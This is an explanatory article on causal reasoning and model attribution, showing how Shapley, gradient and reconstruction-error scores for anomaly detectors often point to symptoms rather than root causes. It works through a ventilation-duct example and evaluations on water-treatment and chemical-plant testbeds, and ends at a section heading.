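# Symptom and cause when a trained model's failure is attributed to its inputs

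## What do attribution, symptom and cause mean?

In many large buildings, a fan pushes air through ducts, and a controller sets the fan's speed using a pressure sensor inside the duct. Suppose the sensor begins to read too low. The controller speeds up the fan until the reading returns to its target, so the rooms get more air than they should. A monitoring model trained on months of normal operation raises an alarm. An engineer computes how much each measurement contributed to the alarm and finds that airflow contributed most. That result is correct, since the airflow is too high, but the fan works properly. The fault is in the pressure sensor, whose reading looks normal because the controller keeps returning it to the target.

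An *attribution* is a score for how much each input, or each internal part, of a model contributed to its output. People debugging a model naturally look first where the score is highest, but what they find there is often a consequence of the fault rather than its cause. Some diagnostic tools for heating and ventilation systems make a similar mistake, listing abnormal supply airflow as a fault when it is a symptom of one. *Development of FDD-ON* (Chen, Fricke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard vocabulary for faults in these systems, partly to address this confusion. The mistake is easier to make and harder to catch with language models, because there is seldom a known fault to check the diagnosis against.

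### Three ways to score an input

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. During training, an optimisation procedure runs the model on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model maps any new input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to an output $f(x)$. The $x_i$ might be sensor readings, pixels or pieces of text. An input attribution assigns each $x_i$ a number for its contribution to that particular output.

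The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. Write $N$ for the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ for the output the model would give on average if only the inputs in the subset $S$ were known. The score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

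The square bracket is what input $i$ adds when it joins the group $S$. The fraction averages this over every order in which the inputs could join. Suppose a model has two inputs and an average output of 10. The output is 14 if only the first input is known, 12 if only the second is known, and 20 if both are. The first input adds 4 when it joins first and 8 when it joins second, so it scores 6. The second adds 2 or 6, so it scores 4. The scores sum to 10, the gap between this output and the average. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) states this property for SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley-based tools. SHAP tools approximate the sum because the number of subsets doubles with each extra input.

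The meaning of "if only the inputs in $S$ were known" depends on how the missing inputs are filled in. One option is to use their typical values given the known inputs, and another is to treat them as unrelated to the known inputs. The second gives *marginal* Shapley values, which can represent only direct effects, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out. An input that influences the output solely by changing another input scores zero, however much it mattered. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) offers one of several fixes, all of which require the user to supply a causal graph over the inputs.

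*Gradient times input* is much cheaper. The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ changes slightly, and the score multiplies it by the input's own value:

$$A_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the model is linear, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, this gives $w_i x_i$, which is exactly input $i$'s contribution to the total. For any other model it is an approximation, which *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) identifies as the first-order part of the change in output between an all-zero input and the actual one. Zero is therefore an unstated reference point, and inputs near zero get little credit. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), two of the three variables in the Lorenz-63 model of convection score almost zero whenever the system passes near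 the centre of its orbit, because their values there are close to zero. Engineers usually rescale sensor data so that zero means "average". If a controller holds a faulty pressure sensor's reading at its usual value, that sensor then scores about zero whatever its gradient.

*Reconstruction error* applies to a particular kind of model, the autoencoder: a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. If the training data are all normal, the network rebuilds normal readings well and strange ones badly, so a large error works as an alarm. To get a score for each sensor $i$ over a window of $T$ time steps, take that sensor's share of the error, with $\hat{x}_{i,t}$ for the rebuilt reading:

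$$e_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(x_{i,t} - \hat{x}_{i,t}\bigr)^2.$$

One bad reading can make an autoencoder reconstruct neighbouring readings poorly, and some methods correct for that. The method in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) looks for a correction that changes as few sensor readings as possible while still letting the autoencoder reconstruct the corrected inputs well. It then reports the three most heavily corrected sensors as candidate root causes. The method assumes that a fault disturbs only a few measurements, which is reasonable if the faulty sensor only logs data but doubtful if it controls a fan, because the fan can then change other measurements.

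All three scores describe the model $f$, and none of their formulas contains a term for how one sensor's reading depends on another's in the building. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) acknowledge in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* that locating an anomaly rigorously takes a causal model of the monitored system. Practitioners rarely have one, so the paper addresses an easier problem, attributing the alarm to the inputs.

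### Faults, symptoms and causes

A *fault* is the thing that changed or was built wrongly, and repairing it would end the failure. A *symptom* is a deviation that the fault produces, and it may cause further deviations. Chen and colleagues describe a chain in which contributing causes lead to faults, which show up as symptoms and end in impacts such as wasted energy. Diagnosis has to work backwards along this chain.

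Working backwards from symptoms to a fault is hard because different faults can have similar symptoms. In their example, a duct-pressure sensor that reads low and an outdoor-air damper stuck too far open have similar effects on the fan's speed, its power draw and the position of the cooling valve. A fault can also have almost no symptoms for a while. A cooling valve stuck nearly shut may go unnoticed in mild weather, when the building needs little cooling. The same fault can also call for different repairs, depending on its cause. A stuck damper may need a loose wire reconnected or a dead actuator replaced.

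Accident investigators have older terms for positions along such a chain. NASA (2017), a since-replaced edition of the agency's mishap rules, defines the *proximate cause* as the event or condition that came immediately before the bad outcome, directly produced it, and was necessary for it. Intermediate causes come before the proximate cause, and root causes come before those. Under the same rules, a root cause must also be something whose removal would have prevented the outcome, so asking whether the failure would have happened without a given cause does not distinguish a root cause from a proximate one.

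NASA also restricts the term "root cause" to organisational factors such as budgets, policies and management decisions, and it expects several of them per accident. French (2021), in the NASA training slides *Preparing For and Reacting to Residual and Unknown Risk*, tells investigators to keep asking "why" until they reach such a factor, a problem that NASA and its contractors cannot correct, an event that was not abnormal, or the end of the data. For debugging a model, it is more useful to define the *root cause* more broadly, as the first cause, among the variables considered, on the path to this particular failure. The root cause therefore depends on which variables are considered. If the list of variables stops at the sensor, the sensor's error is the root cause, but if the list also includes the maintenance schedule, the root cause may be a skipped calibration.

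### Causal models and interventions

To say precisely which variable lies upstream of which, researchers use a *structural causal model*: a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill, with no noise. Assume someone has pressed the igniter and put the meat on, and the example reduces to a chain of three variables, gas → flame → meat, each running from 0 (off, or raw) to 3 (high, or well done):

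$$\text{Flame} := \text{Gas}, \qquad \text{Meat} := \text{Flame}.$$

With the gas at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat is well done. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the variables downstream of it change accordingly. We intervene on the flame by replacing its equation with $\text{Flame} := 1$ and leaving the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare, and the gas is still at 3.

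This is different from seeing a low flame. On an untouched grill, a low flame is good evidence that the gas is low, but it is no evidence about the gas if someone has set the flame low by other means, because the intervention removes the arrow from gas to flame. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this operation as surgery on the model and draws the same distinction between acting and observing. Attribution scores for a monitoring model are computed from observed readings, so they have the same ambiguity.

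In this picture, a fault is an unwanted intervention made by nature or a careless installer. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) builds a method on that idea. It represents every quantity with two variables, its true value and its recorded value. If the process itself breaks, the true value changes and the change spreads to everything downstream. If only the record is wrong, nothing else changes, because nothing in the model depends on a record.

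The duct sensor falls between the two. Its error is a measurement error, but it spreads because the controller acts on the reading. A causal model of the duct therefore needs an arrow out of the sensor (sensor error → fan speed → airflow). Setting the fan speed by hand returns the airflow to normal but leaves the sensor wrong, while correcting the sensor restores both fan speed and airflow. The last variable in the chain received the highest attribution, and *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) notes that even some methods that do use causal models similarly tend to favour the nearer cause.

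### Three questions that look like one

"Why did the model do that?" can mean at least three things:

1. Which inputs moved the output?
2. What in the world produced those inputs?
3. What in training made the model respond to them that way?

An alarm from a real building shows how these questions differ. Wachsenegger, Buruzs and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Sustainable Building Operations*, trained autoencoders on ventilation data from a transport terminal. All six of their detection methods flagged the same period around 3 and 4 December 2023. Per-sensor reconstruction errors pointed to return-air and supply-air temperatures, which answers the first question. For the second, the researchers checked the weather and found heavy snow and cold, which may have made the system run unusually or disturbed the sensors. They had no confirmed fault records, so they could not say whether anything had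 broken, and they warn that Shapley scores identify statistical contributions, not causal faults. A plausible guess for the third question is that the training data held few days like those two. If so, the remedy is to add more winter data rather than send a technician to the terminal.

Answering the second question may even require data that the attribution did not cover. *Investigating Explainable AI-enhanced Anomaly Detection Methods for Emergency Shutdown Mitigation* (Lambert and Singh, 2025) studies an industrial heat pump with 115 recorded variables and four emergency shutdowns. It notes that a root cause can lie outside the time window that the detector flagged, in which case scoring the inputs in that window cannot identify it.

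The third question needs its own methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to inputs, to training examples and to internal components, and shows that all three use the same techniques. The most direct way to score a training example is to remove it, retrain the model and measure how the output changes. This is an intervention on the training data, but it takes too much computation for a large model, so most methods estimate the result without retraining.

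### The parts of a language model

A language model is a trained model that takes text and continues it. Nearly all current ones are *transformers*. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, often dozens, and each layer adds something to every vector.

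A typical layer has two parts. Its *attention heads* move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds information from those positions, weighted accordingly. The layer's *neurons* then work on each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and uses the result to scale a fixed direction that is added to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

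*Activations* are the numbers the network computes between input and output. They change with each prompt, while the weights change only during training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* then changes the weights further by training on a smaller set of examples chosen to instil some behaviour.

A language model has a loop similar to the one in the duct, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. A wrong step early in the model's written reasoning can cause later wrong steps, and an attribution for the final answer may then point to text that the model itself produced.

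The investigator of a language model has one advantage over the building engineer. A transformer is already a structural causal model whose equations are all known exactly, and a researcher can set any activation to any value and observe the effect. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, depends on this. But the weights are constants in that causal model, and the training examples that shaped them are upstream, outside the model. Experiments on activations can therefore make the answer to the first question much more precise without answering the third.

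Scoring an internal part of a model is also not the same as experimenting on it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed Shapley scores for *latents*, directions in a network's activations that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, picks out and that people can often read as concepts. The rankings disagreed with the effects the paper measured by intervening. When a sentiment signal was inserted, the scores located it fairly well, at 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When one was deleted, the scores did no better than chance, at 0.520 and 0.509, even though a separate readout registered the deletion correctly in 77% of cases. The paper's explanation is that a deletion spreads over many latents, each of which changes too little to detect. It is still unknown whether this holds beyond the paper's set-ups. If it does,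 a model that misbehaves because training weakened something, such as a habit of refusing, will be harder to diagnose by attribution than one that misbehaves because training added something.

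## Why does an attribution point to the symptom?

We can work out the attribution for the duct with the faulty pressure sensor exactly, using some invented numbers. The controller holds the pressure reading at 250 pascals (Pa), and each pascal of true pressure moves 4 m³ of air per hour, so the normal airflow is 1,000 m³/h. (Real airflow does not rise in proportion to pressure, but that makes no difference here.) The monitoring model receives the pressure reading and the airflow as inputs, but not the true pressure.

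The sensor then starts to read 50 Pa low. The reading falls to 200 Pa, and the controller speeds up the fan until the reading is back at 250 Pa. By then the true pressure is 300 Pa and the airflow is 1,200 m³/h.

Suppose the model's anomaly score is a sum of squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations (the usual size of that input's fluctuations). Let the standard deviation be 10 Pa for the reading $p$ and 40 m³/h for the airflow $a$. Then

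$$s = \left(\frac{p-250}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{a-1000}{40}\right)^2 = 0^2 + 5^2 = 25.$$

To get Shapley values, fill in each missing input with its normal value. The score is 0 if neither input is known, 0 if only the reading is known, 25 if only the airflow is known, and 25 if both are. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can join gives

$$\phi_p = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(25-25) = 0, \qquad \phi_a = \tfrac12(25-0) + \tfrac12(25-25) = 25.$$

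The airflow gets all the credit and the sensor reading gets none. (Filling in missing inputs by averaging over normal data, instead of using one normal value, gives 24 and −1.)

As a description of the score, this is right. Feed the model an airflow of 1,000 instead of 1,200 and the score drops to zero. As a repair instruction, it is wrong. A technician who follows it will inspect a fan that works, and may slow the fan by hand to stop the alarm. The airflow then returns to normal, the reading falls to 200 Pa, and the alarm comes back with the pressure reading as its top contributor. The same thing would have happened from the start if the fan had been running at a fixed speed:

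| Situation | Reading (Pa) | True pressure (Pa) | Airflow (m³/h) | Score | Credit to reading | Credit to airflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 250 | 250 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 50 Pa low, controller running | 250 | 300 | 1,200 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Sensor 50 Pa low, fan speed fixed | 200 | 250 | 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same fault and attribution method and differ only in the controller. The controller removes deviations in the reading by creating one in the airflow, so feedback control hides the fault at its source.

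The reading's Shapley value would still be zero with a cleverer model, even one that has learned that airflow should be four times the reading and raises the alarm because it isn't. The reading equals the normal value that would replace it, so adding it to the known inputs never changes the output, and every term in its Shapley sum is zero.

In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant under feedback control. They scored the network's inputs with SHAP and with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. When the plant lost its supply of one reactant, both methods pointed to the valve that feeds that reactant in. The fault was the lost supply, and the valve's controller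 was presumably moving the valve to make up for it.

For faults affecting the reactor, the same three variables stood out: the reactor's temperature, the temperature of the cooling water leaving it, and the cooling valve. These faults include a sticking cooling valve and a change in the temperature of the incoming cooling water, which call for different repairs. The plant does not measure the incoming water's temperature, so no attribution to the inputs could have identified it. Gravanis and colleagues consider the results reasonable because they identify the right part of the plant, which is useful but not enough to choose the repair.

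### Unfaithful attributions

Researchers also call an attribution *unfaithful* when it is wrong about the model itself. If a tool gave the duct's pressure reading 15 points and the airflow 10, the attribution would be unfaithful, because the pressure reading adds nothing to the anomaly score. It would still lead the technician to the broken sensor, but only by luck.

An investigator can check whether an attribution is unfaithful using only the model, by changing the inputs and seeing whether the output moves as the attribution implies. If it does not, a better attribution method may help. To check whether a faithful attribution points to a symptom, the investigator needs knowledge of the building or an experiment on it, such as holding the fan's speed constant, which a more accurate description of the model cannot replace.

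An attribution method can miss a known fault because it misdescribes the model, or because it correctly describes a model that responds to the fault's symptoms. So how often a method finds known faults does not measure its faithfulness.

### Correlated inputs, delays and baselines

The duct example has only one symptom. A real monitoring system would probably also record the fan's speed and power draw, which would both rise with the airflow. If all three rose by five standard deviations, the anomaly score would be 75, with 25 points for each symptom and still none for the sensor. The highest-ranked inputs can therefore all be consequences of a single fault.

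Correlation also makes the division of credit somewhat arbitrary. If two inputs always rise and fall together, a model can rely on either one and predict equally well, so their scores may depend on chance in training. To compute the scores, many methods feed the model combinations of inputs that never occur in practice, such as a high airflow with a slow fan. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that these unrealistic inputs make attributions unreliable, because the detector learned only from combinations that do occur. They also note that methods which rank inputs by the size of their deviation often mistake a symptom for the cause, which they call the "symptom-as-cause" trap.

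The input an attribution points to depends on when it is computed, because the controller's response shifts the deviation from the sensor reading to the airflow. After a sudden sensor error, the pressure reading is off target only until the controller responds, so an attribution computed in the first few seconds would point to the sensor, and one computed a few minutes later would point to the airflow. If the sensor instead drifts by 1 Pa a day, the controller keeps up, and the reading never visibly leaves its target while the airflow rises by 4 m³/h a day. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off on day 30, and no earlier window would contain an abnormal pressure reading.

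The *baseline* is whatever replaces an input when a method treats it as missing. Common choices are zero and the average, but Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) warn in *ShaTS* that these bias the result if they do not reflect how the data are distributed. The duct example shows how much can depend on this choice. If the model checks whether airflow is four times the reading, with a score of $((a-4p)/40)^2$, and the baseline is fixed at normal values, the airflow again gets 25 and the reading 0. Now suppose the training data include periods at other pressures, so that the baseline for a missing reading can depend on the airflow. An airflow of 1,200 normally goes with a reading of 300, and that pair raises no alarm. The alarm now occurs only when both actual values are present, so each gets 12.5. With the original sum-of-squares score, however, the same baseline gives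 the reading −12.5 and the airflow 37.5. A baseline that respects correlations can therefore reveal a hidden fault, but only if the model has learned the relation that the fault broke.

### Tests where the answer is known

Staged attacks on industrial plants are a good test of attribution because the attacker knows which part was tampered with. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested five anomaly detectors and eight attribution methods on 156 manipulations. Some came from public datasets recorded at two water testbeds in Singapore, where the operators overwrote the values of chosen sensors and actuators (pumps, valves and other parts that act on the plant) and recorded how everything else responded. SWaT, a small treatment plant, supplied 43 manipulations, and WADI, a distribution network, supplied 24. Fung and colleagues added the other 89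 on a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process.

Earlier results had looked good. Kravchik and Shabtai had found that a detector's largest errors located eight out of ten SWaT attacks, but SWaT contains 32 attacks, and nobody had checked the rest. Fung and colleagues ranked all the variables by prediction error at the moment each alarm went off:

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated part ranked first | Ranked in top ten | Average position |
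|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, one variable at a time | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD, one variable at a time | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU network | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM network | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

The average position is a fraction of the list's length, so a random order would average about 0.5. On SWaT's list of 51 variables, 0.187 means roughly ninth or tenth place. The two weakest detectors examine each variable separately. Fung and colleagues suggest that this makes them especially likely to flag parts that are merely responding to the manipulation.

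Fung and colleagues also tested the more elaborate methods gradient times input, SHAP, and LEMNA, which fits a simpler model to the detector's behaviour near the input. At the moment of the alarm, each method did worse than the raw errors on each of the three neural networks, putting the manipulated part at average positions between 0.19 and 0.26. This may be partly because Fung and colleagues, following earlier work, adapted SHAP and LEMNA to explain only the detector's prediction for the variable with the largest error, which is the wrong prediction to explain if that variable is a symptom.

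A second experiment helps separate unfaithfulness from the plant's own behaviour. The researchers took a window of normal data and treated the detector's prediction for it as the true outcome, so the error was zero. They then shifted one input by two standard deviations. They made this change only in the data, so the rest of the plant could not respond to it. Gradient times input and LEMNA beat the raw errors on every dataset and network, and SHAP did so on both water datasets. With the convolutional network on SWaT, the average rank of the shifted input (lower is better) was 2.6 for gradient times input and for SHAP, 3.8 for LEMNA, and 16.4 for raw error.

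These three methods can therefore find a changed input when nothing else has changed, which suggests that poor descriptions of the detector are not the main reason they fail on real attacks. The experiment also removed ordinary prediction errors, so it cannot show exactly how much of the difference comes from the plant's response. Integrated gradients did worse than plain gradient times input even in this artificial setting. Fung and colleagues think the baseline is the cause, because no single reference input represents an industrial plant's normal behaviour well.

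### Timing and type of manipulation

In one SWaT attack, the operators raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which caused a purification stage to shut down. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger the alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the plant had responded and many other variables had drifted from their expected values.

To measure the effect of timing, Fung and colleagues recomputed the attributions on a window that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA's average position improved from 0.246 to 0.112 on the convolutional network and from 0.242 to 0.083 on the GRU. It did about equally well on manipulations that the detector had missed. When the alarm sounds, an operator does not know when the manipulation began, but could later try several windows on the recorded data.

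Alarms can also come too early for attribution, because the window then contains mostly normal data. When the researchers left out attacks that the convolutional network detected within the first 50 time steps, the average position under raw error improved from 0.187 to 0.121.

Waiting can help when the aim is to identify the kind of cause rather than the part. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model sorts abnormal readings into equipment faults, environmental effects and attacks. When the alarm went off, the model mislabelled 58% of attacks as equipment faults or environmental effects. Six hours later, it labelled 73% of attacks correctly.

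The type of manipulation also made a large difference. Even when the window started at the right moment, ranking by the neural networks' raw error put manipulated sensors at an average position of about 0.15 to 0.16, but actuators at 0.31 or worse. LEMNA did very well on actuators with a continuous range, at 0.034, and poorly on those with discrete settings such as open and closed, at 0.25 to 0.29. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat a valve's on/off setting as if it could take any value in between. Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones with every method, and manipulating several parts at once worsened LEMNA's average position from about 0.07 to 0.25.

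Gradual changes were the worst case. On the simulator, the researchers compared a sudden change to a sensor with a slow ramp to the same value. Only five cases were usable, because all the detectors had to catch every version. With the convolutional network, the average delay before detection rose from 200 to 1,232 seconds, and the changed sensor's average position in LEMNA's ranking went from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than in a random order. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the increase is worrying because real sensors often fail by drifting.

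The duct sensor would be harder still, because its reading stays at its target. In the real attacks, the manipulated value was on average 3.25 standard deviations from normal, so the evidence was usually in the data.

Imperfect rankings can still be useful. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical lists of suspected variables from 1 to 5. A list of ten variables averaged 4.29 if it omitted the variable responsible 5% of the time, and 1.57 if it did so 40% of the time. A weighted combination of raw error, gradient times input and LEMNA outperformed each method alone, and the researchers judged it good enough to be moderately useful to operators.

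### Later tests on the same plants

*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It uses the same detector set-up and ranking measure, and averages the attributions over the 50 time steps after each alarm. On SWaT, SHAP ranked the attacked part first only 6.27% of the time and LEMNA 6.22%, compared with about 2% for guessing. The paper's own method, which also models interactions between pairs of variables, reached 6.8%. When an attack hit several parts at once, that method scored 25% and SHAP 10%.

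On WADI, however, SHAP ranked the attacked part first 70.67% of the time when the attack hit a single part, so attribution to inputs can evidently work well on some plants. Avdalović and colleagues do not explain the gap between the two datasets. One possible reason is that WADI's manipulations are larger, reaching 91 standard deviations compared with SWaT's 36, and large manipulations are easier to locate.

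Mishra and colleagues obtained even worse results for SHAP on SWaT. On average, its top three variables included 5.5% of the manipulated ones, while picking three of the 51 variables at random would give 5.9%. On a second dataset, from a distributed computing system with ten variables, it scored 31.1%, where chance is 30%. Their own method, which compares an anomaly with similar normal states, reached 53.7% on SWaT, so SHAP's failure there does not mean the data lacked the necessary information.

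### Air-handling units with and without fault labels

*Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults* (Meas, Machlev and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem similar to the duct one in a real building, a shopping mall in Estonia. The researchers collected 14 months of data from the mall's ventilation, and an engineer labelled five kinds of fault, including 894 samples of "fan pressure sensor malfunction". The researchers then trained a classifier made of decision trees to predict the labels. For the pressure sensor fault, it scored 0.998 on the F1 measure, which combines missed faults and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

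In one of these diagnoses, which was explained with SHAP, the fan speed had dropped from 75% to 30% and the pressure reading from 44.51 to 3.59 Pa. The classifier gave a 97.73% probability of a pressure sensor fault, and SHAP attributed 68.26% to the fan speed and 12.9% to the pressure reading. So the diagnosis was a sensor fault, but the attribution pointed mostly to the fan. The two are consistent because the classifier had learned from the engineer's labels which pattern of readings goes with which fault, and the attribution only shows which readings it used to recognise the pattern. One of the seven engineers who reviewed the explanations objected that the pressure should have counted for more than the fan speed. That is a sensible objection as a statement about the building, but the two readings fell together, so the classifier could have relied on either.

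The labels are only as reliable as the engineer's judgement. Another reviewer wanted to see the previous day's data before ruling out the building's normal schedule as the reason for the drop. That doubt is reasonable, since a fan that is simply slowing down also produces low pressure. The near-perfect F1 score measures agreement with the labels, so it can't show whether they are correct. The score may also be inflated, because the researchers split the samples at random, and readings taken 15 minutes apart in the same episode could end up in both the training and test data.

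Unlike the shopping mall data, the transport terminal data had no fault labels. When Wachsenegger and colleagues applied SHAP to their autoencoders' reconstruction error, they could see which sensors and moments made the readings unusual, but they could not match them to a known fault. In one episode in August 2024, SHAP attributed most of the error to a single sensor at a single time step. This narrows an operator's search, but the sensor may have failed, or it may have correctly recorded a brief change in the air. The researchers suggest that warm weather may have played a part.

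Attributions from different models can agree and still point to the symptom. For the snowy December episode, two autoencoders with different designs gave the same two temperature sensors as the main contributors. This makes a quirk of one network a less likely explanation. But both networks were trained on the same data and given the same readings, so if one attribution points to a symptom, the other probably will too.

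The terminal's hand-written rules flagged only one group of events in the analysed period, 43 carbon dioxide readings below 350 parts per million. Outdoor air contains about 420, and ventilation cannot bring an occupied building below that level, so the sensor was probably wrong. The rule could identify a sensor fault because the engineers who wrote it knew which readings are physically implausible, whereas an autoencoder learns only which readings are rare.

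## How can a root cause be told from a later cause?

Correcting the duct's pressure sensor and setting the fan speed by hand would both end the excess airflow, so a root cause needs a stricter test than whether changing it would have prevented the failure. *Probability of Root Cause* adds a second condition. A variable is a root cause of an outcome, for one particular patient or machine, if:

1. changing the variable would change the outcome in this case, and
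2. no other variable acts on the outcome through it.

In symbols, let $W_v$ be the value the outcome $W$ would take if an intervention set the variable $V$ to $v$. Let $V_u$ be the value $V$ would take if an intervention set some other variable $U$ to $u$. Then $V$ is a root cause of $W$ if

$$W_v \neq W_{v'} \ \text{ for some } v, v', \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{V_u} = W_{V_{u'}} \ \text{ for all } U, u, u'.$$

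The fan speed meets the first condition but not the second, because the sensor error affects the airflow by changing the fan speed. The sensor error meets both, unless the list of variables includes something that caused it. The outcome has to be the excess airflow and not the alarm, since slowing the fan only replaces one abnormal input to the alarm with another. The definition also doesn't allow variables to affect each other in a loop, so it applies once the controller has settled (sensor error → fan speed → airflow).

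### One patient at a time

The words "in this case" matter. Suppose that an unhealthy diet can cause heart disease, which can cause high blood pressure, and that a patient has all three. The paper distinguishes four types of patient who would have this same medical record:

| Would a better diet have prevented the heart disease? | Would the blood pressure be normal without the heart disease? | Root cause of the high blood pressure |
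|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither diet nor heart disease |
| Yes | No | Neither diet nor heart disease |
| No | Yes | Heart disease |
| Yes | Yes | Diet |

Diet comes first in the causal graph for all four, but it is the root cause for only one. Methods that pick the earliest variable would therefore often be wrong, even with the right graph.

Tracing causes backwards one step at a time can also fail, because something that causes an effect's cause need not cause the effect itself. The paper shows this with two equations, $X_2 = 1 - X_1$ and $Y = X_1 \text{ or } X_2$. For example, $X_1$ could be a main pump, $X_2$ a backup that runs only when the main pump is off, and $Y$ the flow of water. If the main pump stops, this causes the backup to run, which causes the water to flow. But the main pump's stopping does not cause the flow, because water would have flowed anyway. An investigator who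 keeps asking "why", as NASA's training slides recommend, could therefore go one step too far. Under the definition, neither pump is a root cause of the flow on its own, but the two together are.

### Why effect size favours the nearer cause

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient with a different diet, so the paper estimates the probability that each variable is the root cause, given what is known about the case. It compares this with an older measure, the *posterior total effect*:

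$$\text{PostTCE}(X_k) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(Y_{X_k=1} - Y_{X_k=0} \mid \text{evidence}\bigr).$$

All the variables are yes-or-no. If both the suspected cause and the failure occurred, the probability of necessity is the probability that the failure would not have happened without that cause.

The paper's Property 1 concerns an earlier variable $X_k$ whose every path to the outcome runs through a later variable $X_i$. The later variable's posterior total effect is then at least as large. The reason is that the earlier variable has to change the later one before it can change the outcome, so its effect is a product:

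$$\text{PostTCE}(X_k) = \text{PostTCE}(X_i) \times \mathbb{E}\bigl((X_i)_{X_k=1} - (X_i)_{X_k=0} \mid \text{evidence}\bigr).$$

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so the earlier cause's effect can at most equal the later one's. The two are equal in the duct, where correcting the sensor and resetting the fan would each be certain to end the excess airflow. If any link in the chain is uncertain, the earlier cause has the smaller effect. Ranking causes by effect size therefore favours later causes even when every effect is estimated perfectly.

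The result rests on three assumptions:

- *No confounding*: no hidden factor influences both a cause and its effect.
- *Cross-world independence*: how one variable would respond to its causes carries no information about how another would respond to its own.
- *Monotonicity*: a cause never prevents anything further down the chain.

The paper also states a version without monotonicity, which compares the sizes of the effects and ignores their signs. Its proof treats the two factors as independent given the evidence. That is correct if every variable has been observed, but it can fail if the investigator knows only that the outcome occurred.

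To obtain the probability that a single variable is the root cause, the paper multiplies its posterior total effect by a ratio: how likely the variable would be without any of the earlier causes, divided by how likely it is with the earlier causes as observed. The paper works this out for a patient who has high blood pressure and every risk factor in a small textbook network:

| Candidate | Posterior total effect | Probability of being the root cause |
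|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| Unhealthy diet | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Heart disease | 0.722 | 0.241 |
| No exercise and unhealthy diet together | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| None of the listed factors | – | 0.222 |

The score for heart disease falls from 0.722 to 0.241 because, in the network, the disease is a third as likely in someone with none of the earlier risk factors. It still ranks above diet, which is reasonable because a better diet would have prevented this patient's heart disease only about 27% of the time.

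In a second example, a gear drive has failed and nothing else is known. One subsystem has a posterior total effect of 0.715 but only a 0.057 probability of being the root cause, because its failures mostly come from one component, which scores 0.460 on both measures. If an inspection shows that this component and one other are working, the most likely conclusion, with probability 0.59, is that none of the listed parts is the root cause. Both examples use networks with known probabilities, so they show how the measure behaves but not how well it would find real faults.

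The calculation needs the joint probabilities of all the variables, an order in which no variable causes an earlier one, and the three assumptions, but not a full causal graph. The paper does not test what happens if the order is wrong. Only variables earlier in the order can disqualify a candidate, so if someone wrongly lists the fan speed before the sensor error, the fan speed automatically meets the second condition. Monotonicity can also fail, and according to the paper, observed data generally cannot test it. If a damper further down the duct sticks partly closed, it reduces the airflow, which could cancel out the sensor error. Adding a second fault would then make the symptom disappear.

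A more basic obstacle in the duct example is that the analysis can identify the sensor error only if the error is one of the recorded variables. Anyone who had already recorded it would hardly need the analysis.

### Which variable departed from its usual behaviour?

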